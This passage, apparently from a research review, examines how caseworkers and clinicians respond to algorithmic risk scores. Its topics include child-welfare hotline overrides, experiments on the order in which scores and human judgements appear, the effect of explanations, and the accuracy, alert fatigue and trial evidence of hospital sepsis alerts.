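Hiding the score from investigators makes it harder for supervisors to explain their decisions. The supervisor who had received complaints called this "tricky", because a caseworker who cannot see the score cannot tell why an apparently minor report led to an investigation. Some workers wanted the tool to help them justify decisions to the people affected.

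Managers, in contrast, can see both the score and the override. The county keeps scores for quality assurance, so if a child comes to harm after a supervisor closes a high-risk report, a reviewer could find both the high score and the supervisor's reason for overriding it. Reviewers are less likely to scrutinize a needless investigation. If supervisors expect more blame for mistakes they make when going against the tool's recommendation, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, they will override the high-risk protocol less often.

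The low-risk protocol could instead reduce the blame on supervisors. A supervisor may be afraid to close even a very low-risk report in case a child is later hurt. If the software has already selected "screen out", the county shares responsibility for that decision. Albright gives a similar explanation for why Kentucky judges released more people without money bail once the legislature recommended it.

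Investigations of low-scoring reports fell after Allegheny introduced its tool, but the low-risk protocol can explain only part of the drop. The protocol covered just 4% of referrals under the 2019 rules, and the first version of the tool had no default to screen out. The scores themselves, or other changes at the hotline, probably contributed.

Judges have more freedom than Allegheny supervisors to leave a risk score out of their explanations. In interviews with the sociologist Sino Esthappan, judges described citing scores selectively to justify their decisions. An Allegheny supervisor cannot ignore the high-risk protocol in the same way, because closing the report requires an explicit override. This makes the supervisor more accountable, but it also means that a decision to close the report needs defending while a decision to investigate does not.

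### Whether the extra effort stops the right overrides

A simple calculation shows how the same paperwork could either improve decisions or prevent useful overrides. Suppose that wrongly closing a report does 4 units of harm and a needless investigation does 1. Let p be the chance that closing the report would be a mistake. A supervisor who cares only about these harms should close the report when:

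4 × p < 1 × (1 − p), which means when p is below 20%

Now suppose that overriding the default costs the supervisor an amount of effort, k, measured in the same units. The supervisor closes the report when:

(4 × p) + k < 1 × (1 − p), which means when p < (1 − k) ÷ 5

If k is 0.25, the limit falls from 20% to 15%. The paperwork prevents overrides only when the chance of a mistake is between 15% and 20%. Closing those reports would have brought little benefit. If supervisors tend to underestimate the danger to children, the lower limit could even improve their decisions.

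But the supervisor does all the paperwork, while most of the harm from a needless investigation falls on the family and the caseworker. Suppose the supervisor gives both kinds of harm only a fifth of their true weight, so they count as 0.8 and 0.2. The limit is then 0.2 − k, which is below zero when k is 0.25. This supervisor would never override the default, even when certain the report was groundless.

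Allegheny's supervisors were not in that position under the first version of the tool, since they overrode at least a quarter of the flags. The evidence is mixed on whether they overrode too many. Chouldechova and colleagues found that override rates varied between supervisors, and that overrides of the highest-risk reports were "difficult to explain". If supervisors were handling similar cases, this variation suggests that some overrides reflected personal habits more than the facts of the report. Requiring supervisors to stop and write a reason could reduce such overrides.

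Workers also had good reasons for some overrides. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that a truant 15- or 16-year-old might get a high score because of the family's past contact with public services, even though missing school did not put the teenager in serious danger. Call screeners described separated parents who repeatedly reported each other, which raised the score each time. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding a mandatory label required a supervisor's approval.

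Requiring a written reason could discourage careless overrides more than careful ones, because a supervisor who knows that the father is in jail can explain the override in a sentence. That advantage depends on someone reading the reasons and taking the good ones seriously, and many of Allegheny's workers did not believe anyone did. Monthly reviews of the override rate put the same pressure on supervisors whether their overrides are usually right or wrong. In its 2024 summary, the county says it plans to give call screeners tailored feedback on the kinds of override that may improve or weaken their decisions.

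## When the score appears and what explanation comes with it

Supervisors in Allegheny County write their reasons after they have seen the decision the software preselected. An agency that wants staff to think harder could instead ask for their own view before showing them a score. Douglas County's teams did roughly this. They opened the score after a first round of discussion, and it rarely changed their plans. The recordings cannot show whether the order was responsible, because no team there started with the score. Other researchers have varied the order in experiments, and some have tested whether people use a score better when the display explains it.

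### Three points at which a score can appear

Suppose a screener with no tool would put a child's risk of removal at 30%, and the tool's estimate is 70%.

If the screen shows the 70% from the start, the screener may anchor on it, that is, begin from that number and adjust, usually by too little. The screener may also read the case notes expecting a serious case and pay more attention to the alarming details. They might settle on 60% and never know that they would have said 30% on their own.

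If screeners have to record an estimate before seeing the score, they can compare, say, their 30% with the tool's 70% and go back to the notes to see why they differ. But people who have committed to an answer are often reluctant to change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, point out that reopening a finished case takes effort and that people tend to favour evidence for what they have already decided. The screener might move only to 35%, even if the tool is right.

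If the score appears only on request, the screener can form a view before deciding whether to ask for it. People sometimes resist advice they did not ask for, so they may take a score more seriously if they requested it. But a screener who is confident and wrong may not ask for it.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, measure the pull of a score like this:

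influence = (final estimate − estimate without the tool) ÷ (tool's estimate − estimate without the tool)

An influence of 0 means the person ignored the tool, and 1 means they copied it. The screener who ends at 60% has an influence of 0.75, and the one who ends at 35% has about 0.13.

### Laypeople who answered before seeing the score

Green and Chen recruited 1,156 online workers to make predictions about criminal defendants and 732 to make predictions about borrowers. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people and estimated the chance that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, or that the borrower would default. The researchers used only defendants whom a judge had released and loans that a lender had granted, so they knew what had happened in every case. They scored each estimate with this formula, in which the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it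 did not:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75. The average scores were:

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Tool's estimate shown from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, before seeing the tool's | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Own estimate first, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants who answered before seeing the tool's estimate and then revised their answers did best. Their advantage over those who saw the estimate from the start was small but statistically significant in both tasks.

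Answering before seeing the tool's estimate may help mainly because people learn from earlier cases, rather than because they avoid anchoring. Participants who answered first already did much better than people without a tool before they saw the estimate for the case in front of them. This advantage accounts for about two-thirds of their total improvement with defendants and three-quarters with borrowers. Green and Chen conclude that participants learned by comparing their earlier answers with the tool's. Staff who have used a score for years would probably have less left to learn.

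Answering first also seemed to reduce racial bias. Among participants who saw the tool's estimate from the start, an estimate higher than people's usual guess had an influence of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. Among those who answered first, the gap was 0.07. These gaps are not fully comparable, because the researchers measured influence against each person's own first answer in the answer-first group and against the average answer of people without a tool in the other. A simpler measure, how far participants' answers differed from the tool's estimate, avoids this problem. Participants who saw the estimate from the start deviated from it towards higher risk by 2.3 percentage points more for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among those who answered first, the difference was 0.6 points.

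In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) focused on what happens when the advice is wrong. They showed photographs of meals to 199 online participants, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

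When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw it from the start picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those the design had slowed down. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions. Slowing people down therefore reduced the harm from bad advice, but much of it remained.

Across good and bad suggestions combined, participants were almost equally accurate with the two approaches (56% and 57%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that participants were correct roughly 72% of the time when they saw a good suggestion immediately and 67% when the design slowed them down. This suggests that people who caught more bad suggestions also made less use of good ones.

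Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between having people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, making them ask for it and making them wait for it, so their results do not favour one of these designs. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort got both parts of the answer right 11% of the time with a design that slowed them down, compared with 2% without one. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Participants also tended to handle wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which might make such designs hard to keep in a real office.

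### Radiologists and doctors

Professionals have habits and knowledge that online workers lack, and they may be more attached to their first answers. Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, while the other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output later revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for radiologists who saw the flag from the start. Most of the difference came from less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were 65% and 67%, perhaps because radiologists looked for those carefully regardless of the AI's output.

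The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Fogliato and colleagues used this cut-off to estimate the triangle's effect. The chance that a radiologist reported a finding jumped at the cut-off by 24 percentage points when the triangle was visible from the start, and by 11 points when the radiologist answered before seeing it. Radiologists who answered first made so few revisions that most of their jump probably had another cause, such as findings just above the cut-off being easier to see. The triangle's effect on those who saw it from the start was therefore probably closer to 13 points, the difference between the two jumps, than to 24.

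Neither order was clearly more accurate. Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI's output from the start and 90% with a provisional diagnosis, but these figures reveal little, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. A better comparison uses the findings on which experts usually agree:

| | AI's output from the start | Own diagnosis first |
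|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The differences are small for an experiment with 19 people, but their direction is consistent with anchoring. Radiologists agreed with the AI more when they saw its output early, whether or not the output was right.

Another disadvantage of answering first was that radiologists less often wanted a colleague's opinion when they saw something the AI had not flagged (6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who had its output from the start). Those who had the output from the start seem to have been more likely to treat the disagreement as a reason for doubt. Answering first did not take noticeably longer, but the radiologists who did so found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

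A more recent trial with doctors also gives little support to answering first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own analysis first scored 82%. Doctors using only ordinary reference sources scored 75%. The three-point gap could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

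These doctors changed their answers more readily than the radiologists did. After they read the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The system showed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis, which may have made it easier to reconsider than a red triangle does. The AI alone also scored at least as well as either group, so doctors who relied on it were usually getting good advice. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order is safer when the advice is poor.

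The trial also revealed a problem with having doctors answer first when the tool is a chatbot. Doctors in that group typed their answers into the system before it produced its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor could mistake this repetition for confirmation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that a clinician's input can make an AI's advice better or worse. A score computed from stored records avoids this problem as long as staff cannot enter their opinion as an input.

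### How far a score moves a professional's decision

A risk score can still sway professionals after they have committed to an answer. In *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024), about 250 lawyers, judges and law students read about two children and said how likely they would be to order each child's removal. They then saw a low, medium or high risk score and answered again. Their first answer was the best predictor of their second, but compared with a low score, a high score moved them about 0.6 to 0.8 points towards removal on a six-point scale.

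Trail had assigned the scores at random, so they contained no information about the children, and participants could not have made better-informed decisions by changing their answers. Participants did not know the scores were random. Trail told them that the tool was 90% accurate and asked what they would do "given the new predictive risk modeling score", which may have encouraged them to change their answers. All participants answered once before seeing the score, so the survey cannot show whether committing to an answer reduced the score's influence.

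The effect of a score can be much smaller when the decision is real. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 alongside each application. The score came from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. Applicants shown with the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to get in, even when the two scores were far apart.

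Anchoring did not show up here even though the score was on the screen while officers read the application, which suggests that it is not automatic. But the university had told officers to treat the score as a rough guide and attached no cut-off or recommendation to it. Officers were also trying to assemble a varied class, and a prediction of admission based on past decisions may have added little to what they could see in the file. A hotline score adds more if it summarises years of records that a screener has no time to read.

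### What a useful explanation has to change

An explanation can make people agree with a tool more often in general, or only when the tool is right. To see why the difference matters, suppose a reviewer's first view conflicts with the tool's recommendation in 100 cases, and the tool is right in 50 of them and the reviewer in the other 50. Without an explanation, the reviewer switches to the tool's recommendation 40% of the time.

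| | No explanation | More agreement in general | More agreement only when the tool is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way when the tool is right | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Gives way when the tool is wrong | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Correct final decisions | 50 | 50 | 65 |

When the tool is right in half of the 100 disputes, an explanation that makes reviewers agree with it more often, whether it is right or wrong, corrects 15 decisions and makes 15 others wrong. If the tool were right in 70 disputes, the same rise in agreement would increase correct decisions from 46 to 58, but a reviewer who always followed the tool would get 70 right without an explanation. If the tool were right in only 30, correct decisions would fall from 54 to 42. Only an explanation that helps reviewers tell good recommendations from bad ones improves decisions in all three situations.

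Few experiments have found explanations that do this. Green and Chen showed some participants which facts had notably raised or lowered the tool's estimate. Their predictions were no more accurate than those of people who saw the estimate alone. With explanations, participants assessing borrowers relied on the tool more when its estimates were more accurate, but those assessing defendants relied on it less.

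Telling participants the outcome after each prediction made them less accurate than people who saw only the tool's estimate. Many reacted to the first outcome by moving their later predictions towards 0% or 100%, as if a defendant who returned to court had posed no risk.

The meal experiment gave people a better chance to catch mistakes. The display listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the AI's errors all came from missing the one with the most carbohydrate. Participants could have found the error by comparing the list with the photograph, but those who saw the suggestion immediately rarely did. Some were also shown the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but this made no significant difference. Every AI display included an explanation, so Buçinca and colleagues could not test whether people would have done better or worse with the suggestion alone.

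Clinicians can miss such mistakes too. In a 2023 randomised study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases and advice from a deliberately biased model. Image-based explanations did not protect the clinicians from the bad advice. Such explanations usually highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model, but a clinician still has to notice when those parts are irrelevant to the diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI-written second opinions on medical cases, mentions the study as part of a wider concern that a plausible opinion can mislead a doctor.

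### Doctors who accepted part of the advice

These experiments mostly treat advice as something people either follow or reject, but a doctor on a hospital ward can accept part of it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied 228 American intensive-care doctors who chose treatments for difficult sepsis cases. Each treatment combined a decision about fluids with one about vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and each case had 14 to 16 possible combinations. Five specialists had rated every combination in advance. Doctors saw one recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few options to avoid, and each doctor also decided one case without advice.

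The researchers chose cases in which the AI often gave poor advice. The table shows how often doctors picked a top-rated treatment, and how often they would have if they had always followed the AI.

| Advice | If doctors had always followed it | What doctors achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

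None of the three formats made doctors significantly better than they were without advice. But doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the recommendation was usually not the best treatment.

Part of the explanation is that doctors adjusted weak recommendations. They chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided doctors did (26.8% compared with 8.0%), with no significant difference between good and poor advice. Agreeing with good and poor advice alike does not improve judgement. However, when the advice was poor, doctors also tended to choose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, and these neighbouring treatments were much more likely to have the top rating than ones further away. Doctors often kept the AI's plan for fluids and changed its plan for vasopressors, a pattern Sivaraman and colleagues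 also saw in a 2023 study.

An audit that counted only exact matches would class these adjusted treatments as overrides, although the advice had shaped them.

The result seems to conflict with the crisis-hotline experiment by Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, where instructions from a biased system swayed people but warnings alone did not. But the hotline participants could only choose between police and medical help, so they couldn't partly follow the advice, while the intensive-care doctors could move one step away from a bad recommendation. A screener who must screen a report in or out faces a choice more like that of the hotline participants.

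The longer lists may also have distracted doctors from the patient. One doctor who saw several options wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." A few who saw a single recommendation said it made them think harder about the case. Only a handful of people made these comments, and the scores depend on five specialists' judgement of six cases, so this explanation for the difference is tentative.

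### Whether explanations would replace workers' own theories

The best argument for explaining a score is that people who get no explanation will make one up. Allegheny's workers experimented with their tool to guess how it worked. Workers in Douglas County blamed scores on criminal records that the model did not use, and someone with a false theory like this may dismiss a sound score. Hospital staff also say they want reasons. In interviews with 15 nurses, doctors and other clinicians for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (Weissman, 2022), some preferred their own judgement to an alert without a clear explanation. One wanted to know how a surprising result had come about, "because then you learn something".

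An explanation could also give screeners the information they need to correct a misleading score. If the screen showed that a high score came mainly from the father's records, a screener who knew he was in jail would have a good reason to discount the score.

The experiments are a weak test of this argument. Green and Chen's participants saw the same facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender. An explanation could show them how the model had weighed those facts, but it could hardly reveal that the model was missing something important. Hotline staff often have information that the model lacks, because they have spoken to the caller. The meal experiment is closer to their situation, since participants could see food that the AI had missed, and its results are discouraging. But online workers earning $2.50 for 26 questions had much less reason to check the AI's output than a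 screener deciding whether a child is safe.

Different mistakes also call for different explanations. To stop workers from mistakenly blaming criminal records for scores, an agency could give them a short, permanent list of what the model uses and what it leaves out. The list would not make any particular score more persuasive. The case of the jailed father requires reasons for the individual score, which are riskier to show. If workers look for faults only in scores they disagree with, as Douglas County's did, reasons would give them more to object to in those scores without prompting them to question the scores they accept.

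## Sepsis alerts: interruption, repetition and false alarms

A hotline screener looks up a score as part of handling each report, whereas a sepsis alert appears without the clinician asking for it. The alert is usually a false alarm, and clinicians who get too many false alarms may overlook an alert for a real case of sepsis.

### How an alert reaches a clinician

A sepsis alert goes off when a score computed from the patient's record passes a cut-off. Some tools use a points score simple enough for staff to work out on paper. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, found that 59 of the English hospital trusts they surveyed had digital sepsis alerts, and that 46 of these used NEWS2, a points score for vital signs. Many of the 46 trigger an alert when the total reaches 5 or a single measurement scores 3.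 Other tools are statistical models that use far more information. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes.

Hospitals choose how hard an alert is to ignore. An interruptive alert, such as a pager message or a pop-up that a doctor must close before continuing, breaks into other work. A passive alert, such as a banner in the chart or an icon on the patient list, stays in place until someone looks at it. Hospitals also choose who receives the alert. A nurse is often nearby and can recheck the patient, but usually needs a doctor or another prescriber to order antibiotics.

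Studies differ in what they count as a response to an alert. A clinician can acknowledge an alert by clicking to confirm having seen it, dismiss it by recording that the patient does not have sepsis, or act on it by examining or treating the patient. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the protocol for the SCREEN trial, required both the bedside nurse and a doctor to acknowledge each alert. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, counted any recorded judgement, including dismissals. Other researchers count only new orders for antibiotics. A hospital where staff dismissed every alert within a minute would score perfectly on the first two measures and badly on the third.

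Dismissing an alert is an override, but an unanswered alert is harder to classify because the clinician may have disagreed with it, treated the patient without recording a response, or never seen it.

### How often an alert is right

The positive predictive value of an alert is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on three things:

- sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert
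- specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who do not trigger one
- prevalence, the share of all patients who have sepsis

The first version of the Epic model, released in 2018, shows how these combine. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, counting any score of 6 or higher as an alert. The table is calculated from the counts they report.

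| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% (843 ÷ 2,552), specificity was 83% (29,775 ÷ 35,903) and prevalence was 6.6% (2,552 ÷ 38,455). The positive predictive value can be calculated from these alone:

true alerts = sensitivity × prevalence = 0.33 × 0.066 = 2.2% of stays

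false alerts = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) = 0.17 × 0.934 = 15.9% of stays

positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts) = 12%

The model flagged about seven patients without sepsis for every patient it correctly flagged. False alarms outnumber true ones mainly because most patients don't have sepsis, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. On a ward where only 2% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 4%.

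A correct alert is of little use if the doctor already knows the patient has sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one in every 38 patients it flagged. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that doctors still gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed.

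The same version did no better in two county emergency departments. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that sepsis followed 7.6% of alerts within six hours and that the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so it could flag patients whose doctors had already begun treatment. The second uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

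They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. For a fair comparison, they set each system's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The last column is calculated from the positive predictive values.

| Health system | Threshold | Prevalence | Specificity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 6.7 |
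| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 4.0 |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of its alerts would have been correct. Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's thresholds. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems.

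The new version was clearly better than the old one, whose positive predictive value was only 7–14% at the same 60% sensitivity. But these figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the new version cannot score them reliably. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so an alert that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of the total.

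The new model may also look more accurate than it is. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and doctors could see the alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both for a patient who did not need them, the patient could count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

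Whether an alert is correct or false can also depend on which definition of sepsis the hospital uses. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits by one definition and 1.2% by another.

### What a lower threshold costs

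Lowering the threshold catches more cases and causes more false alarms. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* shows the effect at several thresholds for an older emergency-department tool, whose score is an estimated probability. The last column is calculated from the positive predictive values.

| Alert when the score reaches | Cases caught | Positive predictive value | False alarms per day | False alarms per true alert |
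|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 76.4% | 5.8% | 9.6 | 16 |
| 0.040 | 79.0% | 5.2% | 11.2 | 18 |
| 0.036 | 80.1% | 4.9% | 12.0 | 19 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.050 to 0.036 raises the average number of false alarms per true alert from 16 to 19, but each additional case caught brings far more false alarms than that. The lower threshold adds about 2.4 false alarms a day and catches another 3.7% of severe sepsis cases. From the table, the department appears to have seen fewer than one such case a day, so the change would find one extra patient roughly every five weeks, during which staff would receive about 80 extra false alarms.

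That could still be worthwhile, because a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm may take only a few minutes to check. But the benefit depends on staff continuing to respond. Suppose they act on 80% of correct alerts at the higher threshold. If the extra false alarms reduced that share to below about 76%, alerts at the lower threshold would lead to treatment for fewer patients with sepsis, even though the software detected more of them.

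Newer models have the same trade-off. Dutta and colleagues found that at a threshold of 9, the second Epic model caught 82% of sepsis cases under the most common research definition. About 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so there were nearly eight false alarms for each true one.

### Counting and muting repeated alerts

Most of these figures count each patient once, however many times the score passes the threshold, but a doctor on the ward might see an alert for the same patient in the morning, afternoon and evening.

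In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second Epic model in both ways on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they counted each patient once, there were 6 false alarms for every true one. When they looked at the scores hour by hour and counted a high score as correct only if sepsis began within the next eight hours, there were 24.

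The gap was even wider for the first version. In the 2021 Michigan data, about eight patients triggered an alert for each one who had sepsis. But according to Healthcare Innovation, doctors who re-examined patients every time the score was high would need to do 109 examinations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for a few hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that muting them for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

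Muting can also hide an important warning. Suppose a patient triggers a false alarm at 8 am and develops sepsis at 2 pm. With an eight-hour mute, a rise in the score at noon would produce no alert. Tuttle and colleagues found that the model's ability to distinguish patients about to develop sepsis fell from 0.62 to 0.53 with muting, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. This was a simulation with a model that ran silently, so no clinician saw the alerts. In practice, a doctor who received the 8 am alert might have watched the patient more closely.

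### Who responds to alerts, and when

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention after many alerts that needed no action. Hospitals can count alerts, but the count does not show whether staff are paying less attention. Wong, Otles and colleagues described the first Epic model as creating "a large burden of alert fatigue", though they had counted alerts, not measured how staff reacted to them. A better test would compare how clinicians respond to similar alerts after receiving many and after receiving few.

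Henry and colleagues came closer to this in a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. The system marks a patient's electronic record with an icon, which a clinician can open to see the reasons for the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis. The clinician does not have to respond. Between 2018 and 2020, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits, including 82% of the visits in which the patient had sepsis. Clinicians recorded a judgement within an hour for 53% of the flagged visits, within three hours for 73%, and eventually for 89%.

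Clinicians were less likely to respond within three hours when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This is consistent with alert fatigue, but a busy day could also produce more alerts and slower responses. The researchers adjusted for new admissions, but that would remove only part of the effect of busy days. They also counted the alerts each unit received, not the alerts each clinician saw.

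By contrast, clinicians who had recently answered a TREWS alert were 22% more likely to respond to the next one in time. Familiarity may have made the tool easier to use, or these clinicians may have liked it more from the start. Emergency-department clinicians were also 22% more likely to respond in time than those on wards. Timely responses were more common during the day shift, from 7 am to 3 pm.

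Henry and colleagues later identified sepsis cases from the patients' records, which gives some evidence of whether clinicians also dismissed the right TREWS alerts. The table covers visits where a clinician responded, and the dismissal figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| | Records later indicated sepsis | Records did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 |
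| Clinician dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and about 25% of the others. About seven in eight dismissals were correct according to the criteria for sepsis, but those criteria again included treatment orders. If a doctor wrongly dismissed an alert and never ordered tests or antibiotics, the patient might not have counted as a sepsis case, and the dismissal would have looked correct.

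Among patients who did have sepsis, clinicians dismissed alerts more often when the patient was younger, lacked typical symptoms or had other severe problems. Dismissals were also more frequent in the evening and at night. Dismissing an alert is a particular concern when symptoms are not obvious, because that is when the alert is most valuable.

### Why quick confirmation does not prove a benefit

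Henry and colleagues found that patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The median delay was 1.85 hours shorter than for patients whose alert the clinician dismissed or did not answer in that time. Both groups had alerts, so this difference does not show that the alert itself brought treatment forward by almost two hours.

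But a doctor who confirms an alert believes the patient has sepsis, and would probably order antibiotics quickly even if that belief came from the patient's fever rather than the alert. The comparison group includes doctors who had decided the patient did not have sepsis. Suppose that, without any alert, doctors would treat obvious cases after one hour and puzzling cases after three. If they confirmed the alerts for obvious cases and dismissed the others, the confirmed group would get antibiotics two hours sooner even if the alerts had no effect.

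The researchers adjusted for differences in age, symptoms and severity, but they could not tell from the records what each doctor already suspected. A trial that randomly hides some alerts would avoid this problem. Two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins receive income from a company that licenses the technology.

### Trials that switched alerts on and off

One such trial, at an American teaching hospital, included 1,123 ward patients who met the criteria for a severe sepsis alert. For 595 of them, the system sent a text page to specialist nurses and, if the patient was under a general medical team, to that team's doctor. For the other 528, it recorded the alert without notifying anyone. Within three hours, 35% of patients in the first group and 37% in the second had a new antibiotic order. Deaths and transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly either.

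A chart review found that about 61% of these alerts were correct, which is unusually high, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the result. But 66% of patients were already receiving antibiotics when the alert went off, and many doctors later said that it had not reflected a real change in the patient's condition. The page gave the patient's bed number and vital signs but did not recommend a treatment.

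The hospital ended the trial early because it wanted to give everyone the alert, but the result still makes a large benefit unlikely. The difference was 1.7 percentage points in favour of patients without a page (95% confidence interval from about 7 points in their favour to 4 points in favour of the paged group). The researchers had expected the alert to raise antibiotic orders by about 4 points.

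*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a similar result from a trial by Scott and colleagues. About 39% of patients received early treatment whether or not clinicians could see an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis.

The much larger SCREEN trial, which covered 45 hospital wards, had a more encouraging result. At first, the alert ran hidden on every ward. Every two months, the researchers made it visible on five more wards, chosen at random, until all of them had it. They reported in *JAMA* that, after adjustment, patients on wards with a visible alert had about a 15% lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days.

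The SCREEN alert used qSOFA, a simple rule based on a few vital signs, so an alert does not seem to need a sophisticated model to be useful. The trial planned to include more than 65,000 patients, enough to detect effects on mortality that a trial of 1,123 could easily miss. However, the trial began in October 2019, and most periods without the alert came early, while most periods with it came after the pandemic had started. The researchers could adjust for changes over time, but the effects of such a large disruption are hard to remove completely.

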